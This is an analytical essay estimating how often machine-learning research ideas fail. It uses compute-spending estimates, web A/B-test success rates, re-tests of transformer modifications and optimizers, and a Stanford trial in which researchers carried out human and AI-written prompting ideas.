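Two workshops specifically invite papers about failed ideas. *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, first held at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, accepts papers about ideas that looked promising but did not work as expected. *Insights from Negative Results in NLP*, which began the same year, covers natural language processing, the part of the field that deals with human language. A good submission explains why the idea failed, which most researchers never do for ideas they drop.

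The number of papers at a workshop on failed ideas depends on how many people want to write up a failure and how many papers the organizers have room for. It could double because people had become more willing to report failures or because the workshop had advertised better, so an increase would not show that ideas had got worse. The organizers also want failures that teach something, such as an idea that seemed sound and failed for an identifiable reason. Long shots that failed are probably much more common, but they don't make decent papers.

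### Where the computing money goes

Companies have to account for their spending, so it is more likely to be recorded than their ideas. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Epoch also estimated that final training runs, meaning those that directly produced a released model such as GPT-4.5, took up 9.6% of that total, or roughly $500 million (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

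Both numbers in that ratio are uncertain. The $5 billion is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. Those documents used projections for the last quarter of the year. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" of accounts. Epoch guessed that this meant two years and doubled the $1 billion. If it meant three, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would make up about 8% of it.

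The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplied together, these ranges give a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even at $1.2 billion, GPT-4.5 would have used less than a quarter of the research and development budget.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

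The nine tenths of OpenAI's research computing spending that went to exploration paid for successful experiments as well as failed ones, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on failed ideas. If a pilot showed that a new training method worked, and OpenAI then used the method in GPT-4.5, the pilot still counts as exploration. Exploration also includes generating synthetic data (training text written by models) and training a series of small models to predict how a large one will behave, which doesn't test an idea that could fail. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

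A smaller final run also raises exploration's share of computing, even if the same ideas fail. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but that its development probably used more when experiments are included. Meanwhile, OpenAI's projected spending on research and development computing had grown to about $9 billion for 2025.

There is a deeper problem, which is that money and ideas fail at different rates. Suppose a laboratory screens its ideas in three rounds, a bit like the process Dean described (the numbers are invented):

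| Round | Ideas tested | Cost per idea | Total cost | Ideas that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million | 100 |
| Medium model | 100 | $500,000 | $50 million | 20 |
| Large model | 20 | $10 million | $200 million | 10 |

Ten of the 1,000 ideas survive, a failure rate of 99%. Those ten cost $105 million of the $260 million, because only ideas that survive the earlier tests get the expensive ones. The failed ideas account for the other 60%. Without the 900 ideas that failed in the first round, the failure rate would be 90%, but total spending would be only about 3% lower. It is therefore hard to tell from spending alone whether 90% or 99% of a laboratory's ideas fail.

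### Experiments that leave a record either way

Web companies have a better method. In an A/B test, or online controlled experiment, a company shows the current version of its product to one random group of users and a changed version to another, and compares the groups on a measure of success that it has chosen in advance. Chance alone decides who sees which version, so a difference larger than the noise must come from the change. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, say that the larger companies start more than 100 such treatments every working day. They collected the success rates that companies and consultants had published, and calculated how many of the apparent wins would be false:

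| Where the experiments ran | Ideas that succeed | Wins that are false (80% power) | Wins that are false (20% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Avinash Kaushik, writer on web analytics | 20% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb Search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

The median is 10%. These figures deserve more weight than anything above because it is hard to leave an A/B test unrecorded. Companies have to enter each experiment in the software that divides up the users before it begins, so a change that does nothing leaves the same record as one that makes a lot of money, and nobody has to publish a paper for the result to be counted. The denominator is every experiment started, a count that Shazeer's memory and DeepSeek's list don't provide.

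Outsiders see only the rates and have to trust whoever calculated them. Kohavi and colleagues warn that the companies may count in different ways and that nobody knows the true rates. The Bing figure comes from a paper that Kohavi and Deng co-wrote about their own experiments, and Kohavi, who worked at Airbnb, got permission to publish its search team's figure. The Netflix figure is weaker, because it comes from a 2007 book on web marketing and because Colson, Sibley and Spiegel, in *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas*, describe it as what Netflix "believes", which sounds more like an opinion than a count.

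Sources differ on how often Google's ideas fail. Colson and colleagues, who were data scientists at the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, write that as much as 96.1% of Google's ideas fail, while Kohavi and colleagues give 90% for its advertising business. The second figure implies a success rate more than twice as high, 10% against about 4%. The two may refer to different products or different definitions of success.

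Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of ideas at Microsoft made a significant improvement, a third made no detectable difference, and a third made things significantly worse. If any higher score counted as a win, as in the careless comparisons described earlier, half of the ideas that made no difference would win by luck, and the success rate would be 50% instead of 33%.

Web companies get false wins too, but these do less damage to the success rate than one might expect. Let s be the true success rate. With a power of 80%, and a 2.5% chance that a useless change looks like an improvement, the share of experiments that appear to win is

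0.8s + 0.025(1 − s)

The chance of a false win is 2.5% rather than the usual 5% because half of all flukes point in the harmful direction. For s = 10%, 8% of all experiments are real wins and 2.25% are false ones, a total of 10.25%. More than a fifth of the wins are false, but the tests also fail to detect real improvements in 2% of all experiments, so the two errors almost cancel out. The company would have a good estimate of how often its ideas work, though its list of successful ideas would be rather unreliable.

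At 20% power, real wins fall to 2% of experiments while false ones stay at 2.25%. The company would then see 4.25% of its experiments win, less than half the true rate, and most of those wins would be flukes. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which a new web page reportedly raised sales by 337%. The old page had 82 visitors and 3 purchases, and the new one had 75 visitors and 12 purchases. They estimate that the test had 3% power to detect a 10% improvement, and that even with Microsoft's high success rate, such a win would be false 63% of the time. They had never seen a gain close to that size in tens of thousands of experiments at four large companies. Airbnb's search team repeats borderline experiments to guard against flukes, according to a comment that Kohavi added to the paper.

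### How far a product change resembles a research idea

Some of these experiments closely resemble machine-learning research. Search engines rank results with learned models, and an engineer who changes such a model at Bing or Airbnb has a hypothesis, a baseline and a score, like any researcher. Other experiments don't involve machine learning, such as one of Kohavi and Dmitriev's examples, which tests whether underlining the links on a results page changes how often people click. Colson and colleagues suspect that the published rates mostly reflect changes that are easy to test, such as page layouts, advertisements and the wording of messages. Because the rates combine all these kinds of experiments, the 8% for Airbnb's search team is a better guide to research on models than the 10% for Booking.com, but it's still a rough one.

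The most useful lesson is that ideas tend to fail more often in older, more optimized systems. Microsoft's overall success rate was about twice Bing's. *Lessons from Ronny Kohavi*, a collection of remarks from a podcast, quotes Kohavi explaining that Bing is "a much more optimized domain" where around 85% of ideas fail. Colson and colleagues compare a company to a climber on a hill in fog. Most steps lead up near the bottom but down near the top, so a climber who is equally skilled at choosing steps will fail far more often near the top. The difference between Microsoft and Bing fits this explanation, but it isn't a clean test because the two figures come from different years and different products.

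If the same holds in machine learning, there is no single base rate for the field. Thousands of people have spent years improving the standard way of training a language model, so a new idea for improving it is like a change to Bing. An idea for a task that few people have worked on probably has a better chance of helping. The failure rates of a person and an AI agent would be comparable only if both started from work that had already been improved to about the same degree. An agent that gets a weak starting program should succeed often, even if its ideas are mediocre.

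Product tests are stricter than most research in at least one respect, because they compare a new idea with the version customers are using. The company has every reason to keep that version in good shape, so an engineer can't succeed just by beating a badly tuned baseline. Product tests also have far more data. To detect a 10% relative change on a page where 3.7% of visitors buy something, Kohavi and colleagues calculate that each group needs 41,642 users. A busy site can reach that number quickly, but no one trains a language model that many times. Machine-learning researchers partly make up for this by looking for larger effects. At Bing, all of a month's successful experiments together usually raised revenue by a low single-digit percentage, and few researchers would write a paper about a gain of that size.

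Product teams may also aim lower. A company that tests more than 100 changes a day can rely on small, safe improvements, while a researcher in Wei's position needs one enormous success and can fail at almost everything else. This suggests that ambitious research fails more often than product changes do, in which case the 8% to 33% in the table would overstate how often it succeeds.

The count for product changes also starts late. Teams build features they believe in, and by then somebody has usually talked them out of their worst ideas. The ideas in the table correspond to those that the hypothetical researcher in the first section piloted or turned into full projects, not to all twelve that the researcher noted down. The success rate at all of these companies would be lower if ideas were counted from the first note.

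Revision has the opposite effect, because a team whose change fails will often adjust it and test it again, and each version counts as a separate experiment. Colson and colleagues expect big wins to come more often from a series of experiments than from a single inspired idea. If each version had an independent 10% chance of success, a team that tried up to five versions of every idea would get 41% of its ideas to work. The real figure would be lower, because versions of the same idea share its flaws. Still, a company could accurately report that 90% of its experiments fail even though well over 10% of its ideas eventually succeed.

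## What happens when published methods are tested again

Published machine-learning methods are rarely compared on equal terms, because each paper has its own code, data and baseline. In a re-test, researchers reimplement many published methods in one shared setup and compare them. This shows how many published successes hold up, but not how many ideas fail, because re-tests leave out ideas that failed and were never published.

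### Nineteen changes to the transformer

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a large re-test of proposed transformer design changes at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Their baseline was a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, built much like Meta's Llama 2, and they trained a new version of it for each change. Every run used the same 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text, the same optimizer settings and almost exactly the same amount of computing. They averaged each finished model's accuracy over 12 benchmarks of common sense, reading and general knowledge. To measure how much this average varies by chance, they trained the unchanged baseline with three random seeds. Its average accuracy was 48.3%, with a standard deviation between seeds of 0.21 percentage points.

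Zhao and colleagues tested 19 modifications, though they report 20 because they count the unchanged baseline. Six of the 19 scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, seven scored within two standard deviations of it, and six scored more than two standard deviations below it.

With 19 tests at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 62% chance that at least one useless change passes. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.26%. By the paper's calculation, two improvements met that threshold. One was Softpick, which changes attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each earlier word gets. The other was HybridNorm, which changes where the model rescales its internal values.

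The researchers then tried 12 of the changes in a model with 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm broke down there. With each of three seeds, its training collapsed between steps 2,800 and 3,500 out of 44,000. Two other changes also collapsed, though both had already done badly at the smaller size. The number of successes therefore depends heavily on the standard:

| Standard | Changes that pass | Share of 19 |
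|---|---|---|
| Any higher average score than the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters | 12 | 63% |
| More than two standard deviations higher | 6 | 32% |
| Also passes the correction for 19 tests | 2 | 11% |
| Also trains to completion at 3 billion parameters and still scores higher | 1 | 5% |

Seven of the 12 changes beat the baseline at 3 billion parameters, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of the seven had been within the noise at the smaller size, and one of those, QK-Norm + GeGLU, rose from seventh place to first. All seven comparisons rely on a single baseline run, so an unlucky seed in that run would make all seven changes look better than they are. But even the smallest gain was more than four times the seed noise at 1.2 billion parameters, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Some of the changes that "did not transfer" may have had effects too small for the first experiment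 to detect.

### How much three seeds can show

The calculation behind the two survivors treats the standard deviation of 0.21 points as if it were exact. It comes from three runs, and with so few, the 95% confidence interval for the true value stretches from about 0.11 to 1.3 points. Student's t-test allows for this uncertainty. For a change with one run, the test statistic is

t = (x − m) / (s × √(1 + 1/3))

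where x is the score of the change, m is the average of the three baseline runs, and s is their standard deviation. The 1/3 is there because m is itself an estimate from three runs. For Softpick, t is (49.22 − 48.29) / (0.208 × 1.155) = 3.87. With only three baseline runs, a useless change would land at least that far from the baseline 6% of the time. For HybridNorm the figure is 11%. Neither result passes even the ordinary 5% threshold. To pass the corrected one, a change would have to differ from the baseline by about 22 standard deviations, and only three of the 19 did, all of them disasters.

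Zhao and colleagues trained Softpick with two more seeds. Its three scores were 49.2, 49.1 and 49.3, all above the three baseline scores of 48.2, 48.2 and 48.5. A t-test on these six runs gives p = 0.0053, which would be good evidence in a single planned comparison but is above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. They say this test needs no correction because it concerns only one method. That would be right if they had picked Softpick before seeing any results, but they describe it as the strongest change of its type, so they seem to have picked it because it scored well.

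Even so, Softpick's gain is probably real. They also trained QK-Norm, another method that improved results, with three seeds. If seed noise is about the same for every version of the model, pooling the three sets of runs gives a much more reliable estimate of the standard deviation, 0.17 points. Softpick's p-value then falls to about 0.0006, which is significant after the correction, while HybridNorm's is about 0.013, which is too high.

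The paper also has some inconsistencies. The main text says that each seed changed both the model's starting values and the order of the data, while an appendix says the order stayed the same. If the appendix is right, the noise floor leaves out variation from data order. The account of the worst failure, Sigmoid Attention, is also inconsistent. Its average accuracy fell by 16 points, supposedly because one benchmark dropped from 42% to nearly zero and the other 11 lost 3 to 8 points each. Those losses would lower the average by at most 11 points.

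A more basic problem is that the Softpick in this re-test is not the published Softpick. In a standard transformer, a function called softmax turns a raw score x for each earlier word into a positive weight, and the weights add up to one. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replaced it with

max(eˣ − 1, 0) / (sum of |eˣ − 1| over all words)

so a word with a negative raw score gets no weight. Zhao and colleagues instead computed the ordinary softmax weights, subtracted the average weight 1/n (where n is the number of words), and set anything negative to zero. With three words and raw scores of 2, 1 and −1, the published formula gives weights of 0.73, 0.20 and 0, while Tencent's gives 0.37, 0 and 0.

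The difference matters because the published version had already failed at a similar size. Zuhri and colleagues found that it matched softmax in a model with 340 million parameters but did worse on every benchmark at 1.8 billion. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 49.4% to 43.5%. They thought this might be because a fifth of the attention heads (the units that each compute their own set of weights) had almost stopped producing output. So on a strict count, none of the 19 changes passed every test in the form its inventors published.

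### Whether the methods got a fair trial

Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for everything instead of tuning them for each method. These settings are ordinary for a Llama-style model, so they probably suit the baseline best. LayerScale, for example, multiplies each layer's contribution by a factor that starts at 0.0001 and grows during training. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this factor grew too slowly under their settings, and note that LayerScale's inventors had chosen the starting value and training settings together.

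They argue that tuning each method separately would bring back the problem they wanted to remove. The worry is reasonable, since researchers usually tune a new method carefully and neglect the baseline, which biases results the other way. But giving the baseline and every change the same tuning budget would avoid both biases. The real obstacle is computing time. Each run kept eight chips busy for about 16 hours, so trying ten settings for each of the 20 configurations would occupy those chips for more than four months.

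Research on optimizers suggests that tuning could change many of the verdicts. Wen, Hall and colleagues compared optimizers with a well-tuned AdamW and found that the best weight decay (a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero) was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. A re-test that used the same value for both would therefore put at least one of them at a disadvantage. They also found that small departures from the best settings could reverse the ranking of two optimizers. Changes to a model's design may be less sensitive to tuning than changes to its optimizer, but nobody has shown that for these 19.

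Some methods had little chance of beating the baseline, for other reasons. Softmax-Cap limits extreme attention scores, which matters in long documents, but scores almost never reached the limit in the 1,024-token passages that Zhao and colleagues used, so its result was bound to fall near the baseline. SSMax is also meant for long texts, and it lost 6 points.

A re-test can badly misjudge an idea if it tries only one version of it, as hyper-connections show. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that passes from layer to layer. In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) keep several copies of this total and let the model learn how to mix them before and after each layer. A model with about a billion parameters improved from 62.5% to 63.8% on their benchmarks with four copies, but didn't improve with one.

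Tencent's version had two running totals, and it left out the mixing before each layer because the shared code gave no access to the layer's input. It scored 2 points below the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and collapsed at 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues attributed this partly to size, saying the original gains came from a model with 671 billion parameters. But Zhu and colleagues reported gains at 1 billion and 7 billion, so the missing parts and the much shorter training (23 billion tokens instead of 500 billion) are likelier explanations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a series of large models that use hyper-connections with an added mathematical constraint to keep signals stable across layers. A tally would count Tencent's re-test as a failure, even though a leading company had repaired and adopted the idea.

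These problems mostly make the failure rate look too high. The study is still useful to an engineer who wants to know which changes help when added to an existing recipe without adjustment. Most don't help noticeably. The study is much weaker evidence of how many would help after a few weeks of careful work.

### The same question in 2021

The Tencent study updates an older one from Google. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) re-tested more than 40 changes to the Transformer in a model with 223 million parameters. They trained every version on the same text, then tested it on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained each version separately to translate English into German. They concluded that most changes did not meaningfully improve performance.

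The improvements mostly fell into three groups. Some were small changes, such as a different activation function (the simple formula a network applies to its intermediate values). Some made the model slower or gave it more parameters, so part of their advantage came from extra resources. The rest were developed in the same codebase used for the re-test. This suggests that methods depend on details of the surrounding code that papers don't mention, though it might also mean that the people who worked in that codebase had better ideas.

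An exact success rate is again hard to give. Of the 51 variants in the results, 15 (29%) finished training with a lower loss than the baseline. But 5 of those 15 were versions of one idea, the gated activation function, and several others had extra parameters. Zhao and colleagues put the number of meaningful improvements at about five. Their own list also counts one idea more than once, since QK-Norm appears in 4 of the 19 changes, once alone and three times in combination.

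Narang and colleagues also kept the training settings fixed, with a few exceptions. They checked how much this mattered for one model, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. With the standard settings, its loss early in training was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the baseline. Only 2 of the 25 other configurations they tried lowered the loss, and the best reached 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap.

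This result gives both sides some evidence. The tuned Universal Transformer still did worse than the baseline, and its improvement came partly from cutting the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, which removes most of what makes the method distinctive. But tuning lowered its loss by 0.135, and 25 of the 36 variants that failed to beat the baseline finished within 0.135 of it. Few of them would have gained as much from tuning, because the Universal Transformer started from unusually poor settings, but some needed only a fraction of that gain to beat the baseline.

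Narang and colleagues replied that a useful improvement should work across a reasonable range of settings. They added that if sensitivity to settings were the main problem, more of the methods should have happened to work with the settings tested. The reply is persuasive about whether the methods are useful, since few engineers will adopt one that needs weeks of tuning, but less persuasive about whether the ideas behind them were right.

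The best changes from 2021 have since become part of the baseline. Tencent's baseline already includes two of the clearest winners, SwiGLU (a gated activation function) and RMS normalization (a simpler way to rescale internal values). GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU, was also a clear winner in 2021, but it made no measurable difference in Tencent's study because it was compared with SwiGLU instead of the older function that both had outperformed. Once an idea is widely adopted, re-testing it or something like it can show no gain. The same effect makes ideas fail more often at Bing than elsewhere in Microsoft, and it means that a falling success rate doesn't imply worse ideas.

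### Recommendations and image similarity

Researchers in other areas have found that much of the reported progress came from weak comparisons. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences for recommending items such as products and films. They could reproduce only 7 with reasonable effort. Well-tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat 6 of those 7. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model, a much older technique.

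The success rate is one in 18 if the 11 methods that nobody could run count as failures, and one in 7 if they are left out. Those 11 didn't fail a test, since they were never tested, but leaving them out probably overstates the field's success rate, because researchers with solid results have less reason to withhold their code.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a program can search for a face or a product by its picture. Papers in this area often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods a decade old. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that many of these papers had compared a new method on a stronger network with an old method on a weaker one. Some had also used the test data to decide when to stop training. When they gave old and new methods the same network and the same search for good settings,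 the improvement over the years was marginal at best.

Inadequate tuning can therefore make a new method look worse or better than it is. A lack of tuning may have hidden good ideas in the transformer studies, while some reported gains in recommendation and metric learning disappeared once researchers tuned the old methods.

### Optimizers, where the verdict keeps changing

Optimizers have had the most careful re-tests. Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers separately at several model sizes. Seven of the ten trained models faster than AdamW in most experiments. Lion and Adam-mini roughly matched it, which their inventors could fairly call a success because both aim to save memory. Sophia gave no significant speedup. If success means beating a tuned baseline, 70% of these methods succeeded, far more than in either transformer study. But the speedups were mostly smaller than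 claimed. Soap came nearest to its original claim, a speedup of 1.4 times, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately.

Even the 70% needs qualifying, because the speedups shrank as the models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, the small remaining advantage in loss over AdamW did not lead to better benchmark scores. AdamW averaged 67.2% across ten benchmarks, while two of the better rivals, Muon and NAdamW, averaged 67.0% and 66.7%.

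Another large comparison produced a different ranking. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models to compare 11 optimizers. AdEMAMix and MARS did best in their largest standard models, which had 720 million parameters, whereas Wen and colleagues had found Muon clearly ahead of MARS. Wen and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with small batches, which make updates noisy, and AdEMAMix and MARS both work by smoothing out noise. Semenov and colleagues also found that several optimizers beat AdamW in short runs but lost much of their lead in longer ones.

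The ranking can even depend on whether the methods are given equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small models. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal time, Muon still led on images, but AdamW led on language because Muon's calculations took up more than half the training time. The paper used a basic implementation of Muon, and Wen and colleagues say that a good one adds less than 10% to the computation. Muon also needed more tuning. A single setting picked at random from a prepared list fell short of the best one by 13.7% on average for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW, so a researcher who tried only one setting might well conclude that Muon doesn't work.

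Predictions from re-tests are even less reliable. Wen and colleagues extended their trend to a model with 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW there. A year later, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA tested models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), they reported that Muon and Soap both consistently beat AdamW, especially with very large batches, where only AdamW got worse.

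The prediction assumed about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so this result doesn't quite refute it. NVIDIA's researchers used datasets of 1 and 3 trillion tokens, and for an 8-billion-parameter model, a trillion tokens is 125 per parameter. Wen and colleagues had themselves found that the advantage of such optimizers grows with more data. Khona and colleagues also had to fix Soap, because its standard form was unstable with large batches. Still, it would have been wrong to count Muon as a failed idea in 2025 because its gains seemed to vanish with model size, at least for the models that companies actually train.

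### When a number fails and when an idea fails

A failed re-test can mean that the original result does not reproduce or that the idea does not transfer, and the two are easy to confuse. A result reproduces if someone who runs the same method on the same data gets the same number, and an idea transfers if it also helps with different code, data or model sizes. The 11 recommendation methods that nobody could run are failures of reproduction. The transformer studies tested transfer, and most of the methods in them may well have worked as described in the original experiments.

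Sophia's published speedup was an honest result that didn't transfer. Wen and colleagues note that its inventors did tune the learning rate of their AdamW baseline, but their data-loading code didn't fully shuffle the training text, and AdamW needs a much lower learning rate when the text is poorly shuffled. With properly shuffled text, AdamW could use a higher learning rate, and Sophia's advantage disappeared. Rerunning the original code might have reproduced the speedup without revealing the flaw.

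Conversely, a reported number may be wrong because of a bug or a lucky seed while the idea is sound, and a later version may work. Transfer is the more useful standard for a failure rate, because people propose methods in the hope that others will use them. But the re-test has to implement the method correctly. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and the six who replied all said it was correct. Tencent's versions of Softpick and hyper-connections would probably not have passed that check.

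### From published successes back to all ideas

All of these studies start from published methods, and nearly all published methods come with a claim of success. A re-test therefore measures a conditional rate, the share of ideas that hold up among those already published as successes. To get from there to all tested ideas, one has to multiply:

share that succeed and hold up = share published as successes × share of those that survive a re-test

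Nobody has measured the first factor for machine learning, and the second varies widely between re-tests. The table therefore combines three invented values for the first factor with three survival rates from the studies above: the share of Tencent's changes that survive the strictest count, the share that beat the baseline by two standard deviations, and the share of optimizers that beat a tuned AdamW.

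| Tested ideas that become published successes | 1 in 19 survives | 6 in 19 survive | 7 in 10 survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 21.0% |

The results range from 0.3% to 21%, so the calculation can't give the missing base rate. It does show why it's a mistake, though a common one, to conclude from a finding like "two thirds of published changes don't help" that two thirds of researchers' ideas fail. If one tested idea in ten becomes a published success, and a third of those hold up, about 97% of tested ideas never become a lasting success.

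The survival rates may not be typical. Zhao and colleagues chose their changes to cover several parts of the transformer and say that the set is not a random sample. They required at least one published test in a model with 500 million parameters or more, which excludes ideas tested only in small experiments. Those ideas would presumably survive less often. Some published successes are false positives produced by noise and repeated attempts, so the survival rate should be lower in areas where researchers try many variants and report the best.

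The product also leaves out good ideas that nobody published. Suppose again that 10% of tested ideas become published successes and 6 in 19 of those pass the re-test, which gives 3.2% of all tested ideas. If one in 20 of the remaining ideas would also have passed after better tuning or a larger experiment, they would add another 4.5%. More than half of the good ideas would then be ones their inventors had abandoned.

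## Trials in which researchers' ideas were assigned and carried out

Two trials avoided the publication filter by fixing a list of human machine-learning ideas before anyone tested them, and both also tested ideas from AI. The trial at Stanford University had expert reviewers judge the results, while the one from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used benchmark scores.

### A hundred hours on somebody else's idea

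Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited researchers to carry out ideas that were not their own. The ideas came from an earlier study, in which 49 researchers and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote proposals. All the ideas concerned prompting, which means improving a trained language model's answers by changing its instructions instead of retraining it. Each participant named some preferred topics, such as factual accuracy or social bias, and received a random idea from one of them without learning whether a person or an AI had written it.

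Participants had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a four-page paper. They could change the datasets, the baselines and the settings, but not the proposed method, and Si and colleagues checked every change. Forty-three people finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas, and they spent an average of 103 hours each. Then 58 other researchers wrote 181 reviews of the projects, also without knowing where the ideas had come from.

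Testing ideas this way is expensive. Participants earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers earned $50 per review. Their pay came to about $123,000 for the 43 projects, before computing costs.

The proposals already had scores from reviewers in the earlier study, so each idea could be compared with its own former reputation. All scores are out of 10:

| Measure | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
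|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The average human idea scored 4.78 for effectiveness, slightly below the 5 that stands for mixed results with very small gains on the review form. A 3 means that the method did about as well as existing ones, and a 6 means noticeable improvements on some tests. The average overall score for human ideas was 3.97. On that scale, a 4 is a rejection, and 6 is the lowest score that would get a paper into a major AI conference.

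### How many of the 19 worked

An average doesn't show how many ideas succeeded, but Si and colleagues published eight randomly chosen projects in full. None received an overall score of 6 or higher. The three human ideas scored 5.3, 4.0 and 3.0, and the five AI ideas scored between 2.3 and 5.0.

The average scores limit how many of the other ideas could have reached 6, the acceptance mark. The overall scores of the 19 human ideas add up to about 75.4 points. Those three ideas account for 12.3, which leaves 63.1 for the other 16. Each idea scores at least 1, which uses 16 of those points and leaves 47.1. An idea needs at least 5 more points to reach 6, so at most nine of the 16 can have done so. At least 10 of the 19 human ideas therefore fell short of the acceptance mark, and the same calculation shows that at least 16 of the 24 AI ideas did.

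The real number of human successes is probably much smaller than nine. Individual reviews of human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and averages of four or five reviews should vary less than that. Even if the 19 ideas' average scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.6, only about two would reach 6. For effectiveness, where reviews varied more, the same method gives about five ideas at 6 or higher. By these rough estimates, about one human idea in ten was good enough for a conference, and about one in four clearly improved on existing methods.

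An idea can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. One human proposal was a way to make a language model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. One copy of the model checks whether a question touches on the forbidden subject, a second answers harmless questions, a third deflects forbidden ones, and a fourth inspects the answer before the user sees it. On multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the system cut the model's accuracy to between 24.6% and 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It did better than all three rival methods in every subject. Reviewers gave it 7.0 for effectiveness but only 5.3 overall, and it would have been rejected.

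This idea could easily have lost to the baselines too. The participant used a program that tries many wordings of a prompt and keeps the best one. Without that program, the model's accuracy on the dangerous questions was 31.7%, 32.0% and 35.8%, and at least one baseline did better in each subject (though the baselines that did better in cybersecurity and chemistry also ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation). A participant who spent less effort on the wording might have reported a much weaker result for the same idea.

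Participants were also free to keep working on ideas that scored low in the trial, and several turned their projects into papers. One of these, PolyPrompt, began as a human proposal for an older type of language model, and the participant adapted it for a modern one.

### The people who did not finish

Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish. Si and colleagues ended one project because the assigned idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the method. They attributed the other 22 cases to personal reasons. That is plausible for a three-month commitment at $20 an hour, but people can more easily find a personal reason to leave when their experiment is going badly. If that happened, the trial missed some of the failed ideas it was designed to record.

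If the 23 unfinished projects had the same mix of human and AI ideas as the finished ones, about 10 of them were human ideas. Counting all 10 as failures would lower the success rate of human ideas for effectiveness from 26% (5 of 19) to 17% (5 of 29). The vague idea was never tested, so it did not fail under the definition used here, but a laboratory that had paid someone to try it would have got nothing for the money.

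The researchers who wrote the human ideas may also not have submitted their best ones. They had agreed that whoever carried out an idea could take ownership of the project, so anyone with a promising idea had a good reason to keep it and submit another.

### Why the AI ideas fell further

Reviewers who saw only the proposals preferred the AI ideas to the human ideas on all four measures, but after the experiments the AI ideas scored lower on all four. The final difference could be due to chance. With each idea counted once, the p-value is 0.18 for the overall score and 0.27 for effectiveness. The difference looks significant if every review counts as separate evidence, but reviews of the same paper are not independent.

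There is much stronger evidence that scores fell further for AI ideas than for human ideas. AI ideas lost 1.98 points overall and human ideas lost 0.63, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004). Comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes much of the variation between good and bad ideas, so 43 projects were enough to detect the gap.

Part of the explanation is that reviewers of a proposal tend to assume the method will work. One reviewer wrote that an AI proposal would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that there might not be a paper at all if they failed. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, as well as missing baselines and heavy computing requirements that hardly any reviewers had noticed at the proposal stage.

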